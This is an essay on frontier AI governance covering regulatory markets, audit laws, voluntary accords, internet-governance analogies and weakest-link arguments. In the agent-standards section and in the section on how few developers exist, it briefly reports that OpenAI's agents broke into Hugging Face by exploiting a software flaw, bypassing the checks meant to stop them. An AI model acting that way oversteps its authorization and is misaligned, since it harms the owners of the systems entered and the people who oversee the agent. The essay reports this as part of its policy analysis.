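In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show they will achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules, inspect its clients and enforce compliance. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would audit them and revoke the licenses of those that failed. One firm could hold licenses in several countries, so the same inspectors could serve many governments without a treaty creating a world agency.

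Critics expect the regulators to compete at being lenient. Suppose one earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a failing report raises the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points. Honesty then costs the regulator

0.5 × $2 million = $1 million.

If it passes a dangerous model instead, it loses nothing unless the government finds out and revokes its license, which is worth, say, $20 million. With a probability *p* of discovery, a false pass is profitable whenever

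*p* × $20 million < $1 million,

that is, when *p* is below 5%. Gujarat's random assignment removed most of the gain from pleasing a client, and the repeated measurements raised the chance of discovery.

There is evidence for this worry from New York, which licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby were more lenient.

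Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results. That should work for frequent harms, because a regulator whose clients have many accidents will stand out within a year or two. With catastrophic risk, a false pass looks just like a correct one until the disaster happens, so *p* may be close to zero. The government would have to check the tests directly, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it buy from others.

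### Audits in California and Illinois

California has enacted part of this idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026, and one of their authors, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The bills regulate auditors, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, but neither requires developers to hire one.

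From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with state AI law to register with California's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which must prove to the agency that they can assess AI risks.

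A developer that wants an audit still picks its own auditor from those the state allows. AB 1405 specifies what the report must contain, including unresolved limits of the audit, and auditors must keep it for ten years. Each year, a verification organization reports to the agency and the Legislature on its own methods, governance and funding. The state can remove a dishonest auditor from the registry and refer it to the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces no penalty under these laws, but it gives up a possible advantage in court, where an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Insurers and judges can take an audit into account, but that is a weak incentive for a company that already doubts it will ever pay for a catastrophe.

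Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028, as Tam notes in *United States*. OpenAI wants federal law to build on SB 315, and its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that each large developer hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Gujarat's old system also legally required companies to hire an auditor every year, so a legal requirement alone is no reason to trust the audits. A company can also make an audit against its own framework easier to pass by weakening the framework. Congress may override Illinois's requirement before the first audit, because the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing such duties.

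California has taken further steps since September. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 2027 and asked experts whether auditors should work inside developers' offices. On November 18 he released recommendations that would require independent testing against state standards throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Hadfield was one of the advisers. If legislators adopt the recommendations, California will have the mandatory demand for oversight that her model depends on and SB 813 lacks.

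### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess both, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord defers turning these steps into law.

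The companies choose the auditors, and *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She runs an audit firm that sells this work and certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, so she would gain from stricter rules, but the Karachi and Gujarat cases support her point.

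The reports go to each company's own directors, and no public authority has a right to see them. Görgen regards this as self-regulation turned into state policy. Trump called the document "a form of protection", and House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned consequences for breaking the agreement without saying what they would be. Directors who read a bad report can act on it, and may fear a shareholder lawsuit if they don't, but nobody outside the company would necessarily know.

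The companies have since accepted some deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before they have minimum standards to audit against. The companies also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date. It is too early to say whether the auditors will find anything, and under the accord the public may never learn about it if they do.

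### An industry body without a regulator

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, two of the other signatories. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulator for American brokers, which can fine brokers and expel them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to join, and the SEC oversees its rules.

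The AI version would lack that backing, at least at first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) says the companies plan to launch it without government oversight by early 2027. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the same reporting, adds that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but that the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

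The White House's encouragement of this intermediary looks like orchestration, except that the intermediary's founders are also its targets. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and decide who is qualified to audit. Its organizers don't expect to evaluate Meta or many open-weight developers at the start, though they might if those companies' models crossed a threshold. Some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to smaller competitors. Even a strict body would have trouble covering companies that never joined. Crowell & Moring also notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination among developers to "pace" AI.

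Developers disagree about how independent auditors should be. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five companies' policies and finds that Anthropic proposes assigning assessors at random, the feature of the Gujarat reform that most directly stops a client from choosing a lenient auditor. Google would create an industry-funded body under government supervision and have established firms audit companies every year, initially on whether they followed their own stated process. Meta's policy doesn't mention external audits. OpenAI would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, certify assessors and receive their technical findings but not block a release, while Anthropic wants a new agency that could block one.

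### Using one audit in several countries

Audits are easier to recognize across borders than penalties are to enforce. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for similar purposes, such as ISO/IEC 42001, after checking for gaps, and OpenAI wants common standards so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions. Penalties depend on governments that control access to a market. Australia announced in November that it would legislate to require every frontier company operating there to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and "significant penalties". It has not yet published a draft law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

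If Australia, California and Illinois all accepted the same report, a developer would save the cost of two audits, and scarce experts would have time to examine more models. But any danger the auditor missed would go undetected in all three. Each government could reduce that risk fairly cheaply by having evaluators it chose and paid repeat a random sample of the tests.

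## What does internet governance show?

People who doubt that AI needs a global regulator often point to the internet, which works across almost every border without one. Tens of thousands of independent networks carry its traffic, and a few organizations coordinate them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes voluntary technical standards that let machines from different makers exchange data. Five regional registries allocate the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names, such as the ".org" at the end of a web address. Tech Policy Press' *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* recounts how universities and government laboratories first managed names and addresses through informal agreements, which developed into ICANN and the registries as the network grew.

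### From draft to standard

New work at the IETF often starts in an open session called a "birds of a feather". Some of these sessions test whether a topic has enough consensus, energy and focus to justify a working group (Wood, 2026, *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna*). A working group revises public drafts until its chair finds "rough consensus", and a steering group of senior engineers reviews the text before publication.

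The IETF relies on rough consensus instead of voting because it has no members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote. A chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support. According to *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), a lone objector can't block a standard simply by objecting, but the group must consider each technical objection and explain any decision not to accommodate it. A proposal with a hundred supporters and five opponents might therefore lack rough consensus if nobody has answered the opponents' objections. An objector who thinks the chair misjudged the consensus can appeal. Resnick wrote the document partly because he saw working groups slipping into majority voting.

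TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites, went through this process between 2014 and 2018. The drafts dropped an older method that let a company decrypt recorded traffic with one stored key, because a thief who got the key could do the same. In 2016 a banking industry group objected that its members used the method to detect fraud and diagnose faults inside their own data centers. The working group debated the objection at length and still left the method out. In a case of forum shopping, the banks' side then got much of what it wanted from ETSI, a European standards body, which published a variant for use inside companies.

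Tests also changed the design. When browser makers tried early drafts on real networks, some older equipment cut off the connections, so the engineers made the opening messages resemble those of the previous version.

Major browsers and websites adopted TLS 1.3 within months of its publication, although nobody compelled them. Adopting it immediately made connections faster and more secure, and browsers could still use the old version with websites that had not upgraded. The incentive to adopt the internet's most basic standards is even stronger, because a network that ignores them cannot exchange traffic with the rest.

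### ICANN and the single root

ICANN has more power than the IETF because domain names depend on a single root, the master list of top-level domains and the servers that answer for each. If two lists named different operators for .com, one web address could lead to two different sites. Nearly every network therefore relies on the same list, and a company that runs a domain such as .com or .org needs an entry in it. These companies' contracts with ICANN require them to pay fees and follow its policies, and ICANN can end a contract after a serious breach. Most country domains, such as Germany's .de, fall outside these contracts.

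ICANN has occasionally used its contracts to block other organizations' plans. In 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the organization that runs .org to a private equity firm for $1.135 billion. Charities feared higher prices and censorship, and California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse. ICANN's board withheld its consent in April 2020, which ended the sale. But when Ukraine asked for Russia's domains to be revoked in 2022, ICANN's chief executive refused, replying that ICANN's job was to keep the internet working.

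Until 2016, ICANN managed the root zone, the internet's list of top-level domains, under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to authorize each change. Other governments resented this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In March 2014 the department offered to hand its role to a system of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share decisions, but it ruled out handing the role to an intergovernmental organization. Open working groups took two years to agree on the details. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to stop the handover in Congress, and four states sued. A federal judge declined to intervene, and the contract lapsed on October 1, 2016.

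The contract had also been a check on ICANN, since the department could have given the work to someone else. New bylaws replaced that check with powers for ICANN's own participants. Five groups representing address registries, country domains, generic domains, individual users and governments can reject a budget, veto a change to the bylaws, or recall the entire board if enough of the groups agree. The bylaws also made the decisions of ICANN's independent review panels binding.

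The handover caused no noticeable disruption. It is harder to judge whether the new checks work, because the five groups have never recalled the board. CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, written by the losing bidder for .africa, says that a review costs millions of dollars in legal fees and that winning may change nothing. A panel found that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws in the bidder's case, but the bidder still did not get the domain. Another applicant won its case and $235,000 in fees, yet ICANN still denied its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. The bidder is not neutral, and the panels decided both cases before the reforms took effect. But Namecheap, a domain seller, later brought a complaint about the removal of price caps. According to the same article, it won on transparency, but the contracts stayed the same.

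A worse failure occurred at AFRINIC, the regional registry for Africa. It tried to take back about six million addresses from a company that it accused of using them outside the continent. The company sued, and in 2021 a court in Mauritius, where AFRINIC is based, froze the registry's bank accounts. AFRINIC then lost its working board, entered receivership in 2023 and elected a new board only in September 2025. Address allocation is divided among five regional registries, each with a monopoly in its own region, and the other four had no authority to take over.

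### Standards that mostly help other people

IPv4, the original internet addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the world's population. IPv6, designed in 1998, provides far more. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* reports that the share of Google's users connecting over IPv6 briefly reached half for the first time on March 28, 2026. A month later, *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, put the worldwide figure at 42% after weighting each economy by its number of internet users.

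IPv6 took 28 years to get halfway to full adoption because an IPv6 machine can't communicate directly with an IPv4 one. A network that upgrades must keep supporting IPv4 until nearly everyone else has moved, so early adopters pay for two systems and wait for much of the benefit. Established providers could instead have many customers share each IPv4 address. APNIC argues that the slow pace isn't a failure, because providers naturally wanted a return on their earlier investments, while newer companies, such as the mobile operator Reliance Jio in India, found it cheaper to build on IPv6. That explains the delay well, but it also means that voluntary adoption followed each company's costs rather than the internet's need for addresses.

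Secure routing is a clearer case of one network doing work to protect others. Networks announce to their neighbors which addresses they can deliver traffic to, and the neighbors traditionally accepted these announcements without checking them. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan but accidentally announced to the rest of the internet that it was the route to YouTube, which took the site offline in much of the world for about two hours.

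To remedy this, the holder of a set of addresses signs a record of which network may announce them, and other networks check announcements against these records and drop the ones that conflict. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) found in February that 60.3% of IPv4 routes matched a signed record, but that networks were checking at only 26.6% of the places it measured. Signing carries little risk and protects the signer's own addresses, while checking mostly protects other people and can drop legitimate traffic from the operator's own customers if the operator makes a mistake.

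Suppose that checking routes costs a network $100,000 a year, saves it $30,000 and saves everyone else $500,000. The network will not check, although the internet as a whole would gain $430,000. Checking also misses forged routes that name the correct destination but send traffic along the wrong path. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of networks had published the records needed for a newer safeguard against such routes.

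Still, partial adoption can be effective if enough large networks take part. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, from the network-monitoring company Kentik, found that routes that fail the check rarely spread beyond a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks drop them. It also found that the signed share of China's routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry began issuing records for the big state-owned carriers. Years of voluntary adoption elsewhere had not brought about this change in China, but one central body did so within a few months. Mistakes made at the center also spread quickly. An error in a signed record for North Korea's few addresses cut the whole country off from the internet.

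### From the Morris worm to FIRST

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled an estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet. Separate ownership did not protect the machines, because they ran the same flawed software. Administrators worked out fixes separately and struggled to share them, partly because many had disconnected from the network.

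Within weeks, the US Defense Department funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to help people respond to such attacks. Other agencies, companies and countries set up their own teams. When another worm struck in 1989, the teams had trouble working together, and in 1990 they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST).

FIRST can't order any team to do anything. Existing members must sponsor a new team, which gives the others some reason to trust it with sensitive information. FIRST also maintains a common scale for the severity of software flaws and labels that specify how widely a recipient may share a warning. A team in Japan can therefore warn one in Brazil within hours, without a treaty or a long negotiation over confidentiality. Both teams have a reason to share warnings, because a flaw discovered in one network probably exists in many others,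 and the team that sends a warning may later need one from the recipient.

Politics has interrupted this exchange. FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In a similar network for AI incidents, teams on opposite sides of a crisis would be the most likely to lose contact during it.

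### How far the comparison with AI holds

Chris McElroy, who has taken part in several internet governance groups, asks in *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* whether a UN-style agency for AI would repeat the mistake of seeking a single global body. Charles Mok replies in *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, also published on CircleID, that internet people like to apply their experience to AI, while most people who work on AI governance have never considered it.

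The biggest difference between the two fields is that a network that departs from basic internet standards loses its connection to everyone else, while an AI developer that ignores a safety standard keeps its customers and may win some from more careful rivals. The closest internet parallel to following a safety standard is checking the routes that other networks announce, which most networks still don't do. ICANN's power would also be hard to reproduce, because AI has no equivalent of the domain name system's root in which every model must be listed before people can use it.

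The number of participants matters too. The internet's many operators and equipment makers could reject a standard that served only one company. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and three of them are already planning to write standards for themselves. But the routing figures suggest that having few participants can also help. If a few very large networks can contain most bad routes, a few developers who agree on a safeguard could cover most use of frontier models, though the developer with the weakest safeguards might not be among them.

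None of these organizations has had to stop a dangerous product before its release. The IETF can decline to publish a protocol but can't forbid anyone to use it, as the banks' alternative to TLS 1.3 showed. CERT teams usually begin work after someone has found a flaw or launched an attack. The 2016 handover is also an imperfect precedent for sharing power over AI, because the United States gave up routine approval of changes to a list, whereas it regards AI as vital to its security.

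### Komaitis's network of evaluators

*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to apply the internet's experience to AI. In September, more than 30 countries, most of them European, had called for stronger controls on frontier AI and suggested exploring a new international institution. Konstantinos Komaitis, a longtime analyst of internet policy, considers their demands for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation essential, but he doubts that a new institution is the right starting point. Governments currently depend on AI companies for much of the evidence needed to regulate those companies, and a new international body would not by itself enable each government to check that evidence.

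He would build that ability in many countries through institutes that test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, might notice a risk in a local language that a Californian evaluator would miss. The institutes would connect their work much as incident-response teams do, using:

- common standards for evaluation, security and reporting;
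- trusted channels for sensitive information;
- accreditation, so that institutes can show they are competent to handle frontier systems;
- controlled access to the models.

Komaitis says that AI is a very different technology from the internet, with a far more concentrated structure, and that nobody should try to recreate the IETF, ICANN or CERTs. He takes from the internet the practice of building expertise close to where problems arise and then connecting it. *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (Komaitis, 2026) had already described how large platforms eroded the internet's early openness.

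The history of computer emergency response teams (CERTs) supports Komaitis's proposal for sharing information more strongly than his proposal for access to models. A university's CERT could inspect the university's own computers without asking anyone, but an evaluation institute needs access to a company's model, which the company can refuse unless the law requires it. Komaitis's network therefore depends on the mandatory testing he endorses, which only governments can impose. If the institutes all use the same tests, a flaw in those tests could also make them all miss the same problem.

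A small version of the network already exists. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have since replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The network has published a guide to best practice in evaluation, according to the British institute (AISI, 2026). China is not a member, and membership does not give an institute the right to inspect a model.

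The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a similar case for a federated network in July 2026. It argues that institutes can develop shared evaluation methods and formats for reporting incidents without waiting for political agreement, which it expects to be slow. The internet's record is strongest in this kind of technical cooperation. The council also wants the institutes to coordinate their responses, which is harder when none of them can restrict a model.

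### Standards for AI agents

Internet-style governance is already developing around AI agents, which need a common way to reach tools, websites and one another. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to software and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies find each other and divide up work. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit for open software projects, now hosts both protocols. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026) reports that developers were downloading MCP's software kits 97 million times a month by February 2026, and that IBM had merged its rival protocol into A2A. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one project may download a kit many times, but Anthropic's main competitors have all adopted MCP. They had the same incentive as the adopters of TLS 1.3, because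 a tool built once for MCP works with everyone's agents.

These standards are not yet settled, although AI Central called them "all but settled" in March. In July, participants at an IETF meeting in Vienna discussed setting up a working group on agent communication. By Forkast's count, they favored a group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describes the show of hands as non-binding, with consensus still to be confirmed on the mailing list. The organizers' slides listed related work elsewhere, including MCP and A2A, that the IETF could coordinate with but "cannot direct". Meta and the software company Sierra have also begun an open protocol for personal agents, with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*.

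*The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that these separate efforts are becoming an "authority layer" for the internet. When an agent places an order or changes a record, whoever receives the request needs to know whom the agent acts for, what that person authorized and whether they can withdraw permission. If agents pass a task along a chain, a technical log might identify every agent without making clear who is responsible. Komaitis and Chowdhury want the protocols to share a rule that every action be traceable to the person or organization that authorized it.

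Two IETF groups illustrate when such a rule might hold. One is writing a standard that lets publishers state whether AI companies may train on their content. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that it does not enforce publishers' wishes or determine whether an AI system respected them, so a company that ignores them faces no penalty under the standard itself. The other group is developing a way for automated visitors to prove their identity cryptographically. A website could turn away any agent that doesn't, which would give honest developers a commercial reason to comply. This check would not stop an agent that bypasses it by breaking in through a software flaw, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

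## What if one lax jurisdiction or developer is enough?

The internet can tolerate a network that neglects its security, because a few large networks contain most of the damage. AI may be less forgiving. A catastrophe might require only one careless developer, or one government that leaves such a developer alone. This is the weakest-link objection to polycentric governance, and it has three premises:

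1. A single actor could cause harm on a global scale.
2. Nobody else could contain the harm once it began.
3. Among all the actors able to cause it, at least one will be lax.

If all three premises are true, strict rules elsewhere won't prevent the catastrophe. The argument also assumes that careful actors can't make the lax one improve or cut it off from what it needs. Most replies challenge this assumption or the third premise. The second premise depends on whether defenders can contain an attack, which is largely a technical question.

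### Sums, minimums and maximums

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good, which people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. If each country *i* contributes an amount *xᵢ*, the world may get the sum of the contributions, the smallest of them, or the largest:

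| Rule | Level of the good | Example | If one country does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ* | Cutting greenhouse gases | The world loses that country's share |
| Minimum (weakest link) | Smallest *xᵢ* | Eradicating a disease | The disease survives |
| Maximum (best shot) | Largest *xᵢ* | Discovering a vaccine | Another country can still discover it |

Kovenock and Roberson trace the term "weakest link" to Hirshleifer's example of a circular island whose residents each build part of a dike. The lowest part determines how well the island can withstand a flood.

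Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than goods that depend on the sum of contributions, which they in turn undersupply less than best-shot goods. An islander who skimps on his part of the dike floods his own fields too, so he gains little by free riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in the laboratory. The objection therefore applies only if some actor doesn't believe in the danger, can't afford the precaution, or gains enough from skipping it. A developer racing its rivals may be such an actor.

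### How the world eradicated smallpox

The economist Scott Barrett applied the three rules to global public goods in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Disease eradication is his clearest weakest-link case. The condition for success, as Barrett set it out in *Global Disease Eradication*, starts from *R*₀, the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. A country eliminates the disease when it immunizes at least

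1 − 1/*R*₀

of its people. For polio *R*₀ is about 6, so the threshold is about 83%. The world is rid of the disease only when the country with the lowest rate reaches the threshold, and immunizing 99% of people in nineteen countries can't make up for 70% in the twentieth.

The last country with the disease often has a strong reason to eliminate it, since it can then stop vaccinating. But Barrett showed that this incentive may not be enough. The country counts only its own benefit from eradication, and its neighbors' immunity already gives it some protection because fewer travelers bring the infection in. If eliminating the disease costs the country more than it gains, other countries have to pay it to act or find some way to compel it.

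Smallpox killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. The World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign against it, and Somalia, the last country with regular transmission, recorded its final case in 1977. According to the Center for Global Development, international donors gave $98 million and the affected countries spent $200 million. Barrett's figures put the benefits at $1.35 billion a year, worth about $45 billion in total. That is 459 times what the donors gave, or about 150 times the combined spending of donors and affected countries.

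Even so, the campaign nearly failed for lack of money. The WHO's members approved the initial budget by two votes, and in the first seven years donors gave a total of less than $200,000 a year in cash. Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that, in theory, funding should not have been difficult, because rich countries stood to gain far more than they had to pay.

The eradication of smallpox shows that countries can solve a weakest-link problem without a world government, although they needed a central body to organize the work. However, the countries that fell behind wanted to be rid of smallpox and lacked money and trained staff, which others could supply. Similar help could let a small AI developer pay for security or testing it already wants, but it would do much less to change a rich developer that considers the testing unnecessary.

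Ostrom's case for acting locally on climate change before there is a treaty is convincing because emissions cuts add up. Suppose twenty countries each produce 5% of the world's emissions and nineteen of them cut theirs by half. Even if the twentieth doubles its emissions, the total falls by 42.5%. Under a minimum rule, where the weakest effort determines the outcome, the nineteen would have achieved nothing. Her argument doesn't establish whether precautions against an AI catastrophe add up as emissions cuts do.

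### Twenty actors and one exception

Suppose that twenty independent actors each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Now suppose strict rules cut the risk from nineteen of them to 0.1% each, while the twentieth stands at 10%. The total is

1 − (0.999¹⁹ × 0.90) ≈ 12%,

and nearly all of it comes from the twentieth. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 71%. Other combinations show where further effort would help most:

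| Risk from each of the nineteen | Risk from the twentieth | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but they illustrate how the risks combine. With the twentieth actor at 10%, restraint by the other nineteen more than halves the total, from 26% to 12%. Once the nineteen are careful, though, they can do little more, since even perfect safety among them would leave a 10% risk. Bringing the twentieth down to 1% would cut the total to about 3%. In *Weak Links, Good Shots*, Cornes (2007) calls goods that lie between a sum and a strict minimum "weaker-link" goods.

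Restraint can also backfire through the leakage that Ostrom described. If customers and engineers leave the careful developers for the lax one, and its risk doubles to 20% as a result, the total risk rises to about 21%, which is higher than when all twenty were at 1%.

### When every actor means well

The objection applies even when no actor is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty nations that all want what is best for the world and can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one expects a net benefit and goes ahead, so the most optimistic nation decides for everyone.

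In their model, an action has a true value *V*, and each actor's estimate of it includes a random error. If each actor has a probability *p* of judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* actors takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose an action's true value is −1 and the errors in actors' estimates of it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of mistakenly going ahead, even though none is selfish or biased toward action. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and about 97% with twenty.

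The decision to publish an open-weight model fits this pattern well, because one developer can make it alone and nobody can reverse it. The actors need not be governments. In the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fueling the Cold War.

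Some remedies require no central authority. Actors can share their evidence, and each can reason that if it is the only one in favor, it has probably overestimated the benefit. In one version of the model, where values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), also recommends deferring to existing laws and customs that prevent unilateral action. It cites scientific journals that agreed to screen papers for information that could help someone build a biological weapon. But an author whom these journals reject can publish elsewhere, and a developer can ignore the advice to be more cautious, so the remedies still depend on the least cooperative actor.

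A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a rule of conformity. People who acted against prevailing opinion have often done good. This is a strong argument against requiring consensus for ordinary inventions, but a weaker one where a single mistake would be irreversible, because the historical record couldn't include a mistake that ended civilization.

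### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's "vulnerable world" argument extends the first premise to private individuals. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, almost anyone can make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials. He suggests that technology may eventually make something comparable possible. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a summary and discussion post, quotes his claim that devastation would then be "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes or act together globally, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use the weapon.

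If a million people had the means to use such a weapon, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would use it that year. Licensing frontier developers, whether through one global body or fifty national ones, would do little to stop people who no longer needed a developer. Bostrom therefore considers surveillance of nearly everyone, with police who could intervene before an attack, and global governance strong enough to cover every country.

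Critics object to both Bostrom's proposal and his reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone looking for unappreciated benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for unappreciated dangers, and he notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't claim that our world is vulnerable. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* denies that mass surveillance would be necessary even if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. In the discussion that followed, its author accepted that Bostrom discusses the dangers of such a system and treats its benefits as a reason in favor of it, not as a final verdict.

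Hanson's point is the more damaging, because a surveillance state is a possible source of catastrophe. If a worldwide system had a 1% chance each year of falling under a tyrant's control, a tyrant would probably control it within a century, and there would be no free country outside it to help. Bostrom's argument does show that a dangerous ability becomes much harder to govern once millions of people have it. This favors acting while only a few people have it, which requires far less policing.

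### How few developers, and for how long?

Only a handful of companies can currently train a frontier model, so regulators have few actors to watch. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Having fewer actors also reduces the unilateralist's curse. If each actor poses an independent 1% risk per year, the total yearly risk is about 5% with five actors and 18% with twenty.

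But more people can misuse a model than can train one. A thief who steals a model's parameters doesn't need the developer's expertise in training. How long the number of people who can misuse frontier models stays small depends on how soon open-weight models match the frontier. Leading developers in regulated countries are not always cautious either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, one of the companies that regulators watch most closely.

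Control over chips offers a way to restrain developers who don't cooperate. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and two South Korean companies and an American one produce nearly all the specialized memory. A few governments can therefore restrict supplies without worldwide agreement. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened controls on chipmaking equipment the following year.

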